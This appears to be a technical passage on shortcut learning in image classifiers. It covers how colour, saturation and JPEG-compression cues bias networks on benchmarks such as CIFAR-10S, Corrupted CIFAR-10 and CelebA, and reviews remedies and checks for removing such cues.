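Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, built CIFAR-10S, a skewed version of CIFAR-10. In five of the classes, they left 95 per cent of the training pictures in colour and converted the rest to grayscale. In the other five, they did the reverse. The alignment rate is therefore 95 per cent and Cramér's V is 0.90. However, colour narrows the answer only to five classes, so a program using colour alone would be right 19 per cent of the time.

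They tested each network on two copies of the full test set, one in colour and one in grayscale. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on the colour copy:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on colour test pictures |
|---|---|
| All in colour | 95.1% |
| All in grayscale | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10S | 89.0% |

A network trained only on grayscale pictures did better on colour pictures than a network trained on CIFAR-10S, where half the training pictures are in colour. When given a colour picture, the CIFAR-10S network had learned to favour the five classes whose training pictures were mostly in colour. Lost information cannot explain the difference, because a colour picture contains everything in its grayscale version.

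The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect's strength. Wang and colleagues report a bias score of 0.074, meaning that on average 57.4 per cent of a class's predictions came from one copy of the test set. If the network predicted all classes about equally often, it assigned about 5,740 of the 10,000 colour pictures to the mostly coloured classes, which contain only 5,000. At least 740 of its roughly 1,100 errors were then conflicting pictures that it wrongly assigned to those classes. Accuracy on conflicting pictures would be between 78 and 85 per cent, so the network still recognised most objects by their content.

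A network can also retain colour information without any bias in its training. A linear classifier using the features of a network trained only on colour pictures told colour from grayscale pictures with 82 per cent accuracy. With the features of the network trained on CIFAR-10S, the accuracy was 99 per cent.

The 89.0 per cent baseline dates from 2019, and the best remedy in the same paper raised it to 92.4 per cent. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports 93.2 per cent, slightly above the result of training on grayscale alone but below the 95.1 per cent for training on colour. A variant in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (2021) uses a skew of 80 per cent, so its results are not comparable with these.

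### A different corruption for each class

In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class has its own usual form of image damage. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) made two versions in *Learning from Failure*. The first uses snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation and saturation. The second uses four kinds of noise, five kinds of blur and the original picture, so only the first is relevant to colour and compression.

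The alignment rate is between 95 and 99.5 per cent, and the conflicting pictures of each class are divided among the other nine corruptions. The unbiased test set contains every combination of class and corruption equally often, so 90 per cent of it is conflicting. These are the results for a ResNet-20 trained in the ordinary way on the first version:

| Alignment rate | Conflicting training pictures | Accuracy, unbiased test set | Accuracy, conflicting pictures only |
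|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,500 | 45.2% | 39.4% |
| 98% | 1,000 | 30.2% | 22.7% |
| 99% | 500 | 22.7% | 14.2% |
| 99.5% | 250 | 17.9% | 10.5% |

Without the link between class and corruption, the same design reached 80.0 per cent on the unbiased test set, so the corruption alone explains little of the drop. The 10.5 per cent in the last row is close to the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. However, a network that guessed would do equally badly on aligned and conflicting pictures, while one that relied entirely on the corruption would get every conflicting picture wrong.

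At an alignment rate of 95 per cent, the shortcut did far more harm here than in CIFAR-10S, although both benchmarks use the same photographs. This is probably because each corruption indicates a single class, so the cue alone gives 95 per cent accuracy on the training pictures, compared with 19 per cent in CIFAR-10S. The comparison is only approximate because the networks and training settings also differ.

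Corrupted CIFAR-10 is often a convenient way to test remedies for shortcuts. Nam and colleagues raised accuracy on the unbiased set from 45.2 to 60.0 per cent at the lowest alignment rate. The dataset is less useful for measuring the effect of saturation or JPEG compression, because each is the usual corruption of only one class and the published averages cover all ten. To measure the effect of saturation, a researcher would have to report separately how often the classifier assigns saturated pictures of other objects to the class that is usually saturated.

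### Bright dogs and dark cats

The third benchmark contains only animals, and its cue is their natural coat colour. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) sorts 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats into bright, dark and other, and leaves out the last group, which includes dalmatians and white cats with dark stripes. One training set has 10,047 pictures of bright dogs and dark cats, and the other has 6,738 of dark dogs and bright cats. The alignment rate is 100 per cent in each, so a classifier trained on one set can be tested on the other, where every picture conflicts with the cue in its training set.

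They also used a mixed test set of 12,500 pictures. Its labels were not public, so they treated the predictions of a network trained on all 25,000 photographs as the correct labels. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 that they first trained on ImageNet, using either colour or grayscale pictures throughout.

| Training set | Colour, opposite coats | Colour, mixed test | Grayscale, opposite coats | Grayscale, mixed test |
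|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright dogs, dark cats | 75.0% | 92.5% | 83.7% | 94.8% |
| Dark dogs, bright cats | 66.5% | 85.2% | 71.9% | 86.9% |

Grayscale conversion helped, but accuracy on the opposite coats remained well below accuracy on the mixed test. The planted cue was largely brightness, and a black cat is still darker than a cream dog in grayscale.

Coat colour also varies with other features, such as breed. If most of the bright dogs are golden retrievers and most of the dark ones are black Labradors, a network trained on the first set has to recognise unfamiliar breeds as well as unfamiliar colours. No simple edit can separate coat colour from breed, whereas converting a CIFAR-10 picture to grayscale changes only its colour. The second training set is also a third smaller, which may partly explain the lower accuracy of the network trained on it.

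*Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) uses the same kind of data but varies the percentage of dogs that are dark from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and keeps the percentage of cats that are light equal to it. At 50 per cent, coat colour does not help to predict the species. At either end, all dogs have one coat colour and all cats have the other, so the training set contains no evidence about whether the developer wants to classify species or coat colour. The paper's own method was most accurate, at 87.5 per cent, when 40 per cent of dogs were dark, which is close to balance.

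### Why the usual face benchmarks test something else

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled for 40 attributes. In the usual benchmark, a network has to recognise blond hair, and gender is the cue because most of the blond celebrities are women. Nam and colleagues found that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 70.3 per cent across the four combinations of hair and gender, but only 52.5 per cent on those where the cue conflicts with the label. The benchmark is still in use. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its tests and measures worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and cue.

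The colour in this benchmark is blond hair, which is part of the label, just as an orange coat is part of what a fox looks like. Saturation, by contrast, is a property of the whole image file, so changing it alters the hair, the skin and the wall behind them together.

Like saturation, a watermark has nothing to do with the face. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions watermarks and colour casts among the simple signals that networks often rely on. But a watermark occupies one place, so a heat map may reveal it and a crop may remove it. A test with watermarks therefore doesn't show whether a method would find a cue that covers the whole face.

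Other face experiments also use content as the cue. Kim and colleagues paired young women with older men, and then the reverse, to see whether networks used age to predict gender. None of these experiments changes the saturation or hue of the faces, so the next example is constructed.

### A saturation cue for smiling faces

Take 10,000 CelebA faces, half smiling and half not. Software raises saturation to 1.5 times its original strength for most of the smiling faces and halves it for most of the others. With an alignment rate of 95 per cent, the groups are:

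| | Saturation 1.5 | Saturation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4,750 | 250 |
| Not smiling | 250 | 4,750 |

Smiling is a better label for this purpose than blond hair, because changing saturation leaves the shape of the mouth intact but makes blond hair greyer or yellower. However, Wang and colleagues point out that smiling correlates with gender in CelebA. Each of the four groups should therefore contain equal numbers of men and women. Otherwise the network could use gender as a second shortcut, which swapping the saturation would not reveal.

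The test needs 1,000 smiling and 1,000 neutral faces of people not in the training set. Each photograph appears in every row below.

| Test set | Smiling faces | Neutral faces |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Conflicting | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Original colours | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grayscale | 0 | 0 |

The control network learns from the same 10,000 faces with saturation assigned at random, which gives 2,500 faces per group. With 2,000 test photographs, each accuracy would vary by chance by only about two percentage points either way.

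Developers also use a validation set to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. If 1,000 validation faces had the same alignment rate as the training set, each conflicting group would contain 25 faces, and one face would change that group's accuracy by four percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that such small groups made the choice of model and settings unreliable. A balanced validation set avoids this, but a developer who doesn't know about the cue would not have one.

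#### How readable is the cue?

Going by the labels of the four groups, saturation alone would predict the smile with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an upper limit because a network receives a picture's colours but not the saturation factor used to produce them. A face in front of a grey wall may still look dull at a factor of 1.5, and one in front of a red curtain may still look vivid at 0.5.

Suppose the average colour strength of the original photographs varies so that about two thirds lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical value. On a logarithmic scale, this is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best threshold lies halfway between the two groups, and measuring average colour strength then identifies the saturation setting with probability

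Φ(ln(s₁/s₂) / (2 × 0.5))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s₁ and s₂ are the higher and lower saturation factors.

| Saturation factors | Setting identified correctly | Smile predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 86% | 83% |
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 58% | 57% |

Both rows have the same alignment rate and the same Cramér's V between setting and label, but the second cue is nearly useless by this measure. A network could do better by using skin, whose colours vary less than those of backgrounds. Still, the calculation shows why a researcher should train a small classifier to recognise the planted setting before concluding that a network is unaffected by it.

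### When colour wins over shape

Networks strongly favour colour when every cue predicts the label equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple shapes against a black background. In the training pictures, colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so each was enough to predict the label. For example, if all squares are red and all ellipses are blue, a network can sort them correctly by either shape or colour. The label it then gives a blue square shows which of the two it learned.

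With three labels, a network that uses only colour scores 100 per cent when the researcher counts colour as the right answer, and 33.3 per cent when the researcher counts shape. A fully connected network and a vision transformer scored almost exactly this. A convolutional ResNet-20 also strongly preferred colour but used some size and shape information. The order of preference was consistent over ten training runs, and when colour no longer predicted the label, size became the preferred cue.

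Scimeca and colleagues explain this by the cues' Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that can produce something. This can't be computed in general, so they instead shrank a ResNet-20 and recorded how many parameters it needed to learn each cue with less than 1 per cent training error.

| Cue | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
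| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

They connect these figures to a theoretical result about networks whose internal numbers are chosen at random. The probability of getting a particular rule f has an approximate upper limit,

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the rule's complexity and a and b are constants, with a positive. If a were 1, ten additional units of complexity would lower the limit about a thousandfold. Simple rules can therefore occupy far more of the space that training searches.

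Further training supported this account. The researchers took networks that relied on shape, disturbed their weights and retrained them on pictures where all the cues agreed. After larger disturbances, these networks drifted towards colour, while colour-based networks stayed with colour. But the link with complexity is not exact, because networks trained from scratch preferred size to shape, yet shape-based networks withstood larger disturbances than size-based ones.

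Networks rely less on colour when classifying real photographs than when classifying plain shapes. In the experiment with dogs and cats, coat colour matched the label perfectly in training, yet the networks recognised 66 to 75 per cent of the animals with the opposite coats. A network that used coat colour alone would have got all of them wrong.

#### Strength and alignment

Nam and colleagues tested whether networks rely on the easier cue by swapping the label and the cue. When networks had to name the object and the corruption was the cue, an alignment rate of 99 per cent reduced accuracy from 80.0 to 22.7 per cent. When they had to name the corruption, which was the easier feature, and the object was the cue, the same alignment rate reduced accuracy only from 99.6 to 98.3 per cent.

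Their training curves also support the assumption that a network learns an easy cue first. The loss on aligned pictures quickly fell towards zero, while the loss on conflicting pictures rose and began to fall only afterwards. When the cue was harder to learn than the label, the two curves were almost the same.

Stronger corruption made the shortcut worse. At an alignment rate of 99 per cent, accuracy on the unbiased test set was 35.4 per cent for the mildest of four levels and 22.7 per cent for the most severe. The trend is more reliable than the exact figures, because the reported accuracy of 44.2 per cent on conflicting pictures at the mildest level cannot come from the same predictions as the 35.4 per cent. Conflicting pictures make up 90 per cent of the unbiased set, so they alone would bring its accuracy to 39.8 per cent.

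Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, found that the easier feature can be either the cue or the intended feature. In pictures that combined a car or truck with a handwritten digit, networks focused on the digit, which was the cue. In Waterbirds, they focused more on the bird, the intended feature, than on the background.

#### Architecture

Network design seems to have more effect on how much a network relies on a shortcut than on which cue it prefers. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, planted a white square whose position depended on the class. Without the square, vision transformers lost the most accuracy, convolutional networks lost the least, and fully connected networks were in between. Networks relied more on the square when they were trained for longer or with higher learning rates, which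 make each training step larger.

That cue was a position, which convolutional networks are poorly suited to using, so the ranking might not apply to colour. In a later comparison that comes closer to testing a brightness cue, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) planted cues in both position and intensity. Convolutional networks at low learning rates were again less likely to rely on these cues completely, while transformers made almost no use of the objects.

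The effect was strongest in transformers without positional encodings, which record where each patch of a picture belongs. The reason may be that such a network can still measure the intensity of patches but has difficulty detecting how they form a shape. Convolutional networks can also be vulnerable, since CIFAR-10S and Corrupted CIFAR-10 produced large failures in them.

#### Pretraining and colour augmentation

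A pretrained network already has features that respond to eyes, fur and ears, which makes the intended label easier to learn. Kim and colleagues credit pretraining for their ordinary networks' fairly good results on dogs and cats. For the same reason, *Network Randomization* (2019) used a network with no pretraining for the bright dogs and dark cats, and Wang and colleagues trained all their CIFAR-10S networks from scratch. Benchmark results for pretrained networks may therefore not hold for networks trained from scratch, and vice versa.

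Random colour changes during training, known as colour augmentation, can weaken a planted cue. Saturation factors multiply if no pixels clip. If augmentation applies a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, faces planted with a saturation factor of 0.5 end up between 0.3 and 0.7, and those planted with 1.5 end up between 0.9 and 2.1. These ranges do not overlap, so the cue remains. They would overlap only if the largest random factor were more than three times the smallest. A paper that reports a planted saturation cue should therefore state its augmentation settings as well as its alignment rate.

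### Errors specific to colour

Hue rotation does not change grey pixels, because they lie at the centre of the colour plane, and it barely changes nearly grey ones. A pixel at distance r from grey moves by 2r·sin(θ/2) when the hue rotates by θ. A quarter turn moves the light brown pixel used earlier by 77 units, but moves a grey-brown pixel of wolf fur, (130, 125, 120), by only 6.

Saturation scaling, like hue rotation, leaves grey pixels unchanged. If 900 of 1,000 badger photographs are grayscale infrared images, rotating the hue of 95 per cent of all 1,000 changes only about 95 pictures. The intended alignment rate is 95 per cent, but most of the badger pictures have no planted cue, and the network can still use their lack of colour to recognise badgers. Before planting a hue or saturation cue, a researcher should remove grayscale pictures and compare colour strength between classes in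 those that remain.

Clipping adds a second cue by changing brightness. At saturation 1.5, the red channel of a bright red lipstick with RGB values (220, 30, 50) would reach 285, but software cuts it to 255. This lowers the lipstick's luma from 89 to 80, so the mouth becomes darker. Faces at saturation 0.5 never clip, because every channel moves towards the luma. A network could therefore distinguish some of the faces even in grayscale, and its use of the mouth would not prove that it was recognising smiles.

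The simplest way to avoid this is to use two factors below 1, such as 0.8 and 0.4. Both groups then go through the same operation without clipping. The researcher can check for clipping by making both versions of a photograph, converting them to grayscale and subtracting one from the other. Only small rounding differences should remain.

If the originals were JPEGs, changing saturation also changes the compression traces in the colour channels. It multiplies the offsets of Cb and Cr from neutral grey by the saturation factor, so gaps of 12 in their coefficient histograms become 18 at saturation 1.5 and 6 at saturation 0.5. The luma traces stay the same if nothing clips, so converting to grayscale removes this difference. Raising saturation produces both more vivid colours and wider gaps, so a swap test in colour cannot distinguish which of the two the network responded to.

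Brightness changes need similar care, because a factor above 1 can clip highlights and a factor below 1 darkens skin and fur as well as the background.

Skin colour complicates any colour experiment on faces. In a second experiment with equally predictive cues, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on UTKFace, a collection of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and found that the networks relied on ethnicity over age and gender. The researchers conclude that networks tend to use skin colour. This fits their results with coloured shapes, but ethnicity labels also correlate with facial shape and hair, and no single labelled attribute accounted for the networks' accuracy. Repeating the experiment with matched skin tones would show how much colour contributed. In the saturation example, each group should have a similar range of skin tones, because the same saturation factor changes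 some skin colours more than others.

A classifier may be right to use an animal's coat colour as evidence. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees turns a fox's orange coat blue, so a wrong answer could mean that the network followed the planted cue or that it lost a useful sign of the species. A control network trained with random hue rotations helps to separate these explanations, but that training also makes it rely less on coat colour. A small saturation change that keeps the fox orange is a fairer test of whether the network relies on how the picture was processed instead of on the animal.

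## Removing the cue and checking that it has gone

A developer who has found a compression or colour cue can change the data, the training procedure or the finished network. Fixing the data helps every network later trained on it, but usually means losing pictures or image detail. Correcting a finished network takes much less work but leaves the dataset as it was.

### Changing the data

The most thorough remedy is to collect every class from the same sources in the same proportions. This also removes cues that nobody measured, such as a sharpening filter that one website applies. It is the most expensive option and is sometimes impossible. For example, the thylacine is extinct, so nobody can take new colour photographs of it.

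A cheaper option is to discard pictures until every class has the same mix of compression settings. For the 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs used to explain Cramér's V, that means keeping 500 high-quality and 300 low-quality pictures of each species, or 1,600 of the 2,000. With two equal classes, the share of pictures that remains is

share kept = 2(1 − a)

where a is the accuracy of the best cue-only rule. This is 80 per cent at a = 0.6, 10 per cent at a = 0.95 and nothing at a = 1.

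Matching several properties at once is harder. To weaken the link between camera settings and topics in Re-LAION-2B, Stojnić and colleagues cut every topic to the size of the least common topic within each combination of settings. V, which measures that link, fell only from 0.255 to 0.166. Cutting images also shrinks the dataset, but a smaller set need not produce a worse network, as the corrected GenImage set showed.

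#### Why saving everything at one quality can fail

Re-encoding every picture at the same quality keeps the whole dataset and takes one line of code, but it works poorly if some pictures had already been compressed more coarsely. The table tracks the striped-pattern coefficient from the JPEG example, whose step size is 2 at quality 95, 12 at quality 75 and 60 at quality 20.

| Original value | Saved at 95 | Saved at 95, then 75 | Saved at 20 | Saved at 20, then 75 |
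|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 26 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 36 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 70 | 72 | 60 | 60 |

Because 60 is a multiple of 12, the second save does not change the heavily compressed values. Across a whole picture, the lightly compressed files now have values at every multiple of 12, while the heavily compressed files have them only at multiples of 60. If the two steps did not divide evenly, the second save would change the values, but it would still leave gaps and would not restore the missing detail. All the files now have the same quantisation table in their headers, so the cue is harder to find but not much weaker.

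Saving everything at quality 20 would work much better. The heavily compressed files would stay as they are, and the others would get the same value for this coefficient in all but about one case in sixty. However, every picture would then lose its whiskers and eyelashes, and networks do much worse at such low qualities. The method also assumes that the block grids line up, which isn't true if a website cropped or resized its pictures after compressing them.

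The new compression therefore has to be at least as coarse as the original. This may explain why random recompression at qualities from 75 to 95 worked well in Stojnić and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, since most ImageNet photographs were originally compressed at quality 96.

The equivalent for colour is to convert every image to grayscale. This removes saturation and hue cues, provided no channel clipped, but leaves brightness differences and the compression traces in the luma. It also removes colour that belongs to the subject, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points.

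### Changing the training

Augmentation changes pictures at random during training, so it needs no new images and no knowledge of which pictures have the cue. Random compression restored the bird classifiers' accuracy on uncompressed pictures, but in that case the researchers had the originals. When a dataset is already biased, the range of compression settings matters. Suppose the smiling faces are saved at quality 50 and the neutral ones at 95, and the software recompresses each picture at a random quality between 30 and 95. Only about 31 per cent of the random settings fall below 50 and are therefore coarser than the smiling faces' existing compression. With the other 69 per cent, the difference between the classes largely remains.

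Blur weakens fine detail whatever produced it. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the strength of a pattern that repeats every P pixels by

exp(−2π²σ²/P²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves stripes that repeat every two pixels with 0.7 per cent of their strength, stripes that repeat every four with 29 per cent, and a pattern that repeats every eight, like the block grid, with 73 per cent. Blur therefore hides differences in fine detail better than it hides the grid, and it does not change an even colour cast.

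Random grayscale conversion removes the colour cue from only some of the training pictures. If the software converts a fifth of them, the network must learn to classify those faces without colour, but it can still use saturation for the other four fifths. A colour picture with the opposite saturation can therefore still mislead it.

Stojnić and colleagues measured what such changes do to a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, with no planted cue. Their standard training already included RandomAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations, and removing any of these generally made the network more sensitive to processing and camera settings. Adding blur noticeably reduced sensitivity to processing but barely affected sensitivity to camera settings. Adding colour jitter (random colour changes), blur and grayscale conversion together had the largest effect, reducing both sensitivities.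 DINOv2, one of the least sensitive encoders, was trained with the same three alterations.

The three together lowered class accuracy from 78.2 to 77.3 per cent on ordinary test pictures but raised it on three unusual test sets.

| Test set | Standard training | With jitter, blur and grayscale |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other damage) | 44.2% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 34.5% | 37.7% |
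| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 26.4% | 30.0% |

Stojnić and colleagues attribute these gains to reduced sensitivity to image processing. That may be part of the explanation, but a network trained on grayscale and blurred pictures also learns to depend less on the subject's colour and texture, which directly helps it recognise sketches. The gain is smallest on ImageNet-C, where the damage most resembles ordinary image processing.

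### Correcting a finished encoder

Retraining a large encoder takes a lot of computation, so Stojnić and colleagues also tried adding a single linear layer to encoders released by other groups. The layer, f, turns the encoder's list of features, x, into a new list of the same length. A linear classifier, h, then predicts the JPEG setting from the new list. The researchers recompressed ImageNet pictures themselves, so they knew every setting without needing the encoder's original training data.

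The layer initially leaves the features unchanged. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep f fixed and train h to predict the compression setting.
2. Keep h fixed and adjust f to lower the following loss.

L = −(α/N) Σ log σ(f(xᵢ)·xᵢ/τ) − (β/N²) Σ log[1 − σ(f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ)/τ)] + (γ/N) Σ KL(1/M ‖ h(f(xᵢ)))

Here N is the number of pictures, M is the number of settings, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The dot stands for the dot product, which is large for similar features.

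The first term keeps the new features close to the old ones, so that the encoder can still recognise cats. The second term pushes apart the features of each pair of different pictures with the same compression setting. This counters the extra similarity that led the nearest-neighbour classifier to mistake a cat for a dog when the two pictures had matching compression. The third term is zero when h gives every setting the same probability. With six settings, if h puts 90 per cent on one and 2 per cent on each of the others, the term is 1.49 for that picture. The researchers used α = 40, β = 20, γ = 1 and τ = 0.1, trained for ten passes in each step, and repeated the pair of steps ten times.

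In tests on one encoder, the second and third terms both helped reduce sensitivity. Omitting the first term made little difference to class accuracy, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of a linear layer. When they used a more complex correction, the first term became crucial.

The table compares the remedies on the ResNet50. Random guessing would identify the JPEG setting correctly 16.7 per cent of the time. Distraction is measured in percentage points.

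| Remedy | JPEG setting predicted | Distraction, JPEG | Distraction, resizing | Distraction, camera type | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The two remedies work better together, but using both lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. Stojnić and colleagues report that class accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in the released encoders they corrected. On ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the gains were largest for the encoders most sensitive to processing, which were supervised ConvNeXt and image-text models such as CLIP. The layer sometimes worsened results for encoders that were less sensitive, such as DINOv2, so it makes sense to measure an encoder's distraction before deciding whether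 to correct it.

Even with both remedies, a linear classifier could still predict the JPEG setting better than chance. The layer can shrink the part of the features that encodes compression without removing it, so a new classifier trained on biased data can give that part more weight and restore the shortcut.

These tests dealt with the weak associations that occur naturally in ImageNet. For a network trained on images whose compression was fully determined by their class, Stojnić and colleagues plotted pictures from two classes and found that the layer separated the classes better. The plot does not show how much of the lost accuracy returned.

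### What the general methods require

Most research on spurious correlations concerns visible cues such as backgrounds. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting a trained network. The methods differ mainly in the information they require, and four need cue labels, which record the cue's value in each picture.

| Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with a high loss | Cue labels and pictures of every combination of class and cue |
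| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on groups of equal size | The same, for a smaller set of pictures |
| P-ClArC | Removes the direction in the features that corresponds to the cue | Cue labels for some pictures and a class with both cue values |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | The same |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds edited pictures in which only the cue has changed | A generator that makes the edits and a teacher who labels them |

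P-ClArC shows the general idea most simply. If v is the direction of the cue, scaled to length 1, and z is the average of the features without the cue, each picture's features x become

x' = x − v(v·x) + v(v·z)

Every picture then has the same value along v, so the later layers cannot use it. But if v also captures part of the smile, the method removes that too.

Delzer and Bender found that the explanation-based methods, the last three in the table, generally did better than the others, and that counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. They also found that needing cue labels limits the practical use of many methods. Labelling by hand is often infeasible, and Delzer and Bender's automated alternative struggled with complex cues and very unequal groups.

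Compression is easier in this respect, because software can read the settings from the original files. But conflicting pictures are still scarce. In the smile dataset with 25 pictures in each conflicting group, deep feature reweighting would have to retrain the last layer on 100 faces, 25 from each of the four groups. With 1,000 classes and 22 compression settings, a collection the size of ImageNet would be split into 22,000 groups, with an average of about 58 pictures in each.

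If compression matches the label in every picture, the first four methods cannot work on the data as they stand. But a developer can resave lightly compressed neutral faces at quality 50. The neutral class then has both compression levels, which meets the ClArC methods' requirement. Software cannot produce the remaining group, lightly compressed smiling faces, from heavily compressed ones.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation does not need conflicting pictures. The teacher can be a person who cannot see compression, because they only have to say whether the edited face is still neutral. The difficult part is the generator, which would have to change the compression traces without changing the mouth.

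Delzer and Bender included colour casts among their cues, so their ranking is somewhat relevant to colour. There is less evidence on compression, because Corrupted CIFAR-10 links it to only one class.

### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many remedies reduce one shortcut but make another worse. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The background matches the label in 95 per cent of the training pictures, and an added object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, independently matches it at the same rate.

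The table shows how far accuracy dropped, in percentage points, when one or both cues contradicted the label.

| Training | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

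When trained with background labels alone, the network relied less on the background but more than twice as much on the object. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports 500 pictures in the balanced test set, so each of the two single-conflict columns is based on about 125. Small changes are therefore weak evidence, including the rise from 15.3 to 15.8 that Li and colleagues count as amplification for one common augmentation. The changes in the table's last two rows are too large to dismiss for this reason.

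They found the same pattern in ImageNet, where many photographs of cartons have a watermark. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but it increased how much a watermark helped in recognising cartons, from 30 to 36 percentage points. The standard ImageNet test set has only 50 carton pictures, so this increase amounts to three pictures.

Stojnić and colleagues found that their adversarial layer, which targeted only JPEG compression, also reduced distraction from resizing and camera type. They say this contradicts the earlier finding, but the two are compatible because they concern different kinds of cue and remedy.

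Compression, resizing and sharpening all change fine detail, so the same features can respond to all three, and weakening those features reduces sensitivity to each. A background and a fireplug have little in common, so a remedy for one leaves the other available as a cue. The remedies that Li and colleagues tested also train the final classifier on biased data. As in the smile example, a cue that the network already relies on weakens the training signal for learning anything else. Removing that cue restores the signal for learning the real subject, but also for learning any second cue. The adversarial layer is trained without this signal because its loss contains no class labels.

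Stojnić and colleagues also did not measure whether their networks relied more on backgrounds, objects or watermarks afterwards. A researcher could test for such a shift by planting both a compression cue and a saturation cue in the same faces, applying a remedy for compression, and running a swap test on saturation.

The problem is more manageable if the developer knows about all the cues. Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each type of alteration, plus a classifier that sets each layer's weight. With this method, accuracy on UrbanCars dropped by only 2.1 points when the background conflicted, 2.7 when the object did and 5.9 when both did. The method requires knowing the types of shortcut in advance, but not which pictures contain them.

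### Shortcuts that someone added on purpose

Some people add faint noise to pictures before publishing them, so that a network trained on them learns the noise and fails on ordinary images. *Availability attacks create shortcuts* explains why this works. The noise for each label is so distinctive that a linear classifier can tell the labels apart almost perfectly from the noise alone. Noise generated in seconds to be this easy to separate worked as well as earlier noise that took dozens of hours to compute for ImageNet.

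*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) reports that simple compression defeats 12 such methods. Grayscale conversion removes noise made of broad colour patterns, and JPEG compression removes noise in fine detail. Neither removes both kinds, so the choice depends on the noise, and both reduce accuracy somewhat on pictures without added noise. *Learning the Unlearnable* (2023) notes that common augmentations are not effective against such added noise.

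In the squeezing experiments with both kinds of noise in the training pictures, converting the pictures to grayscale lowered test accuracy from 36.07 to 18.93 per cent. Removing the colour shortcut apparently left the network relying more heavily on the other one. This bears on the dispute about side effects because it suggests that faint cues unrelated to the subject do not always weaken together.

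JPEG compression can erase noise that someone added to a detailed picture, but its success here does not extend to natural compression cues. In a heavily compressed smile dataset, one class has lost detail that further compression cannot restore.

### Acceptance checks

A developer should repeat the dataset audit and the swap test on the network, then test the network on pictures from a new source, because a network can pass any one of these checks and still rely on a shortcut.

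#### Repeating the audit

If the developer re-encodes the smile dataset at quality 75, Cramér's V between the quantisation table and the label drops to zero, but the network can still use the gaps in the smiling faces' coefficients.

A better audit uses the pictures as the network receives them. The developer takes faces from one class, trains a small classifier to predict their old compression setting, and tests it on other faces from that class. Any accuracy above guessing means traces of the setting remain. Using a single class prevents the classifier from inferring the setting from a smile. The audit requires records of the old settings and would miss a cue that nobody recorded.

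#### Repeating the swap test

A swap test can be useless if the test pictures are already compressed. In originals saved at quality 50, the example coefficient might be 24. Saving it at quality 95, with a step of 2, leaves it at 24, and so does saving it at quality 50, with a step of 24. The two versions are almost identical, so the prediction does not change, however much the network relies on compression. Before trusting a negative result, the tester should confirm that the uncorrected network's predictions do change on the same pictures.

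A second cue can also hide the effect of the first. In UrbanCars, swapping one cue at a time would have greatly underestimated how much accuracy the ordinary network lost when both cues conflicted with the label. The same could happen if smiling faces are both more compressed and more saturated, so the test should include pictures in which both compression and saturation are changed.

The number of photographs also limits how low a flip rate the test can establish. If none of n predictions changes, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, or 1.5 per cent for 200 photographs.

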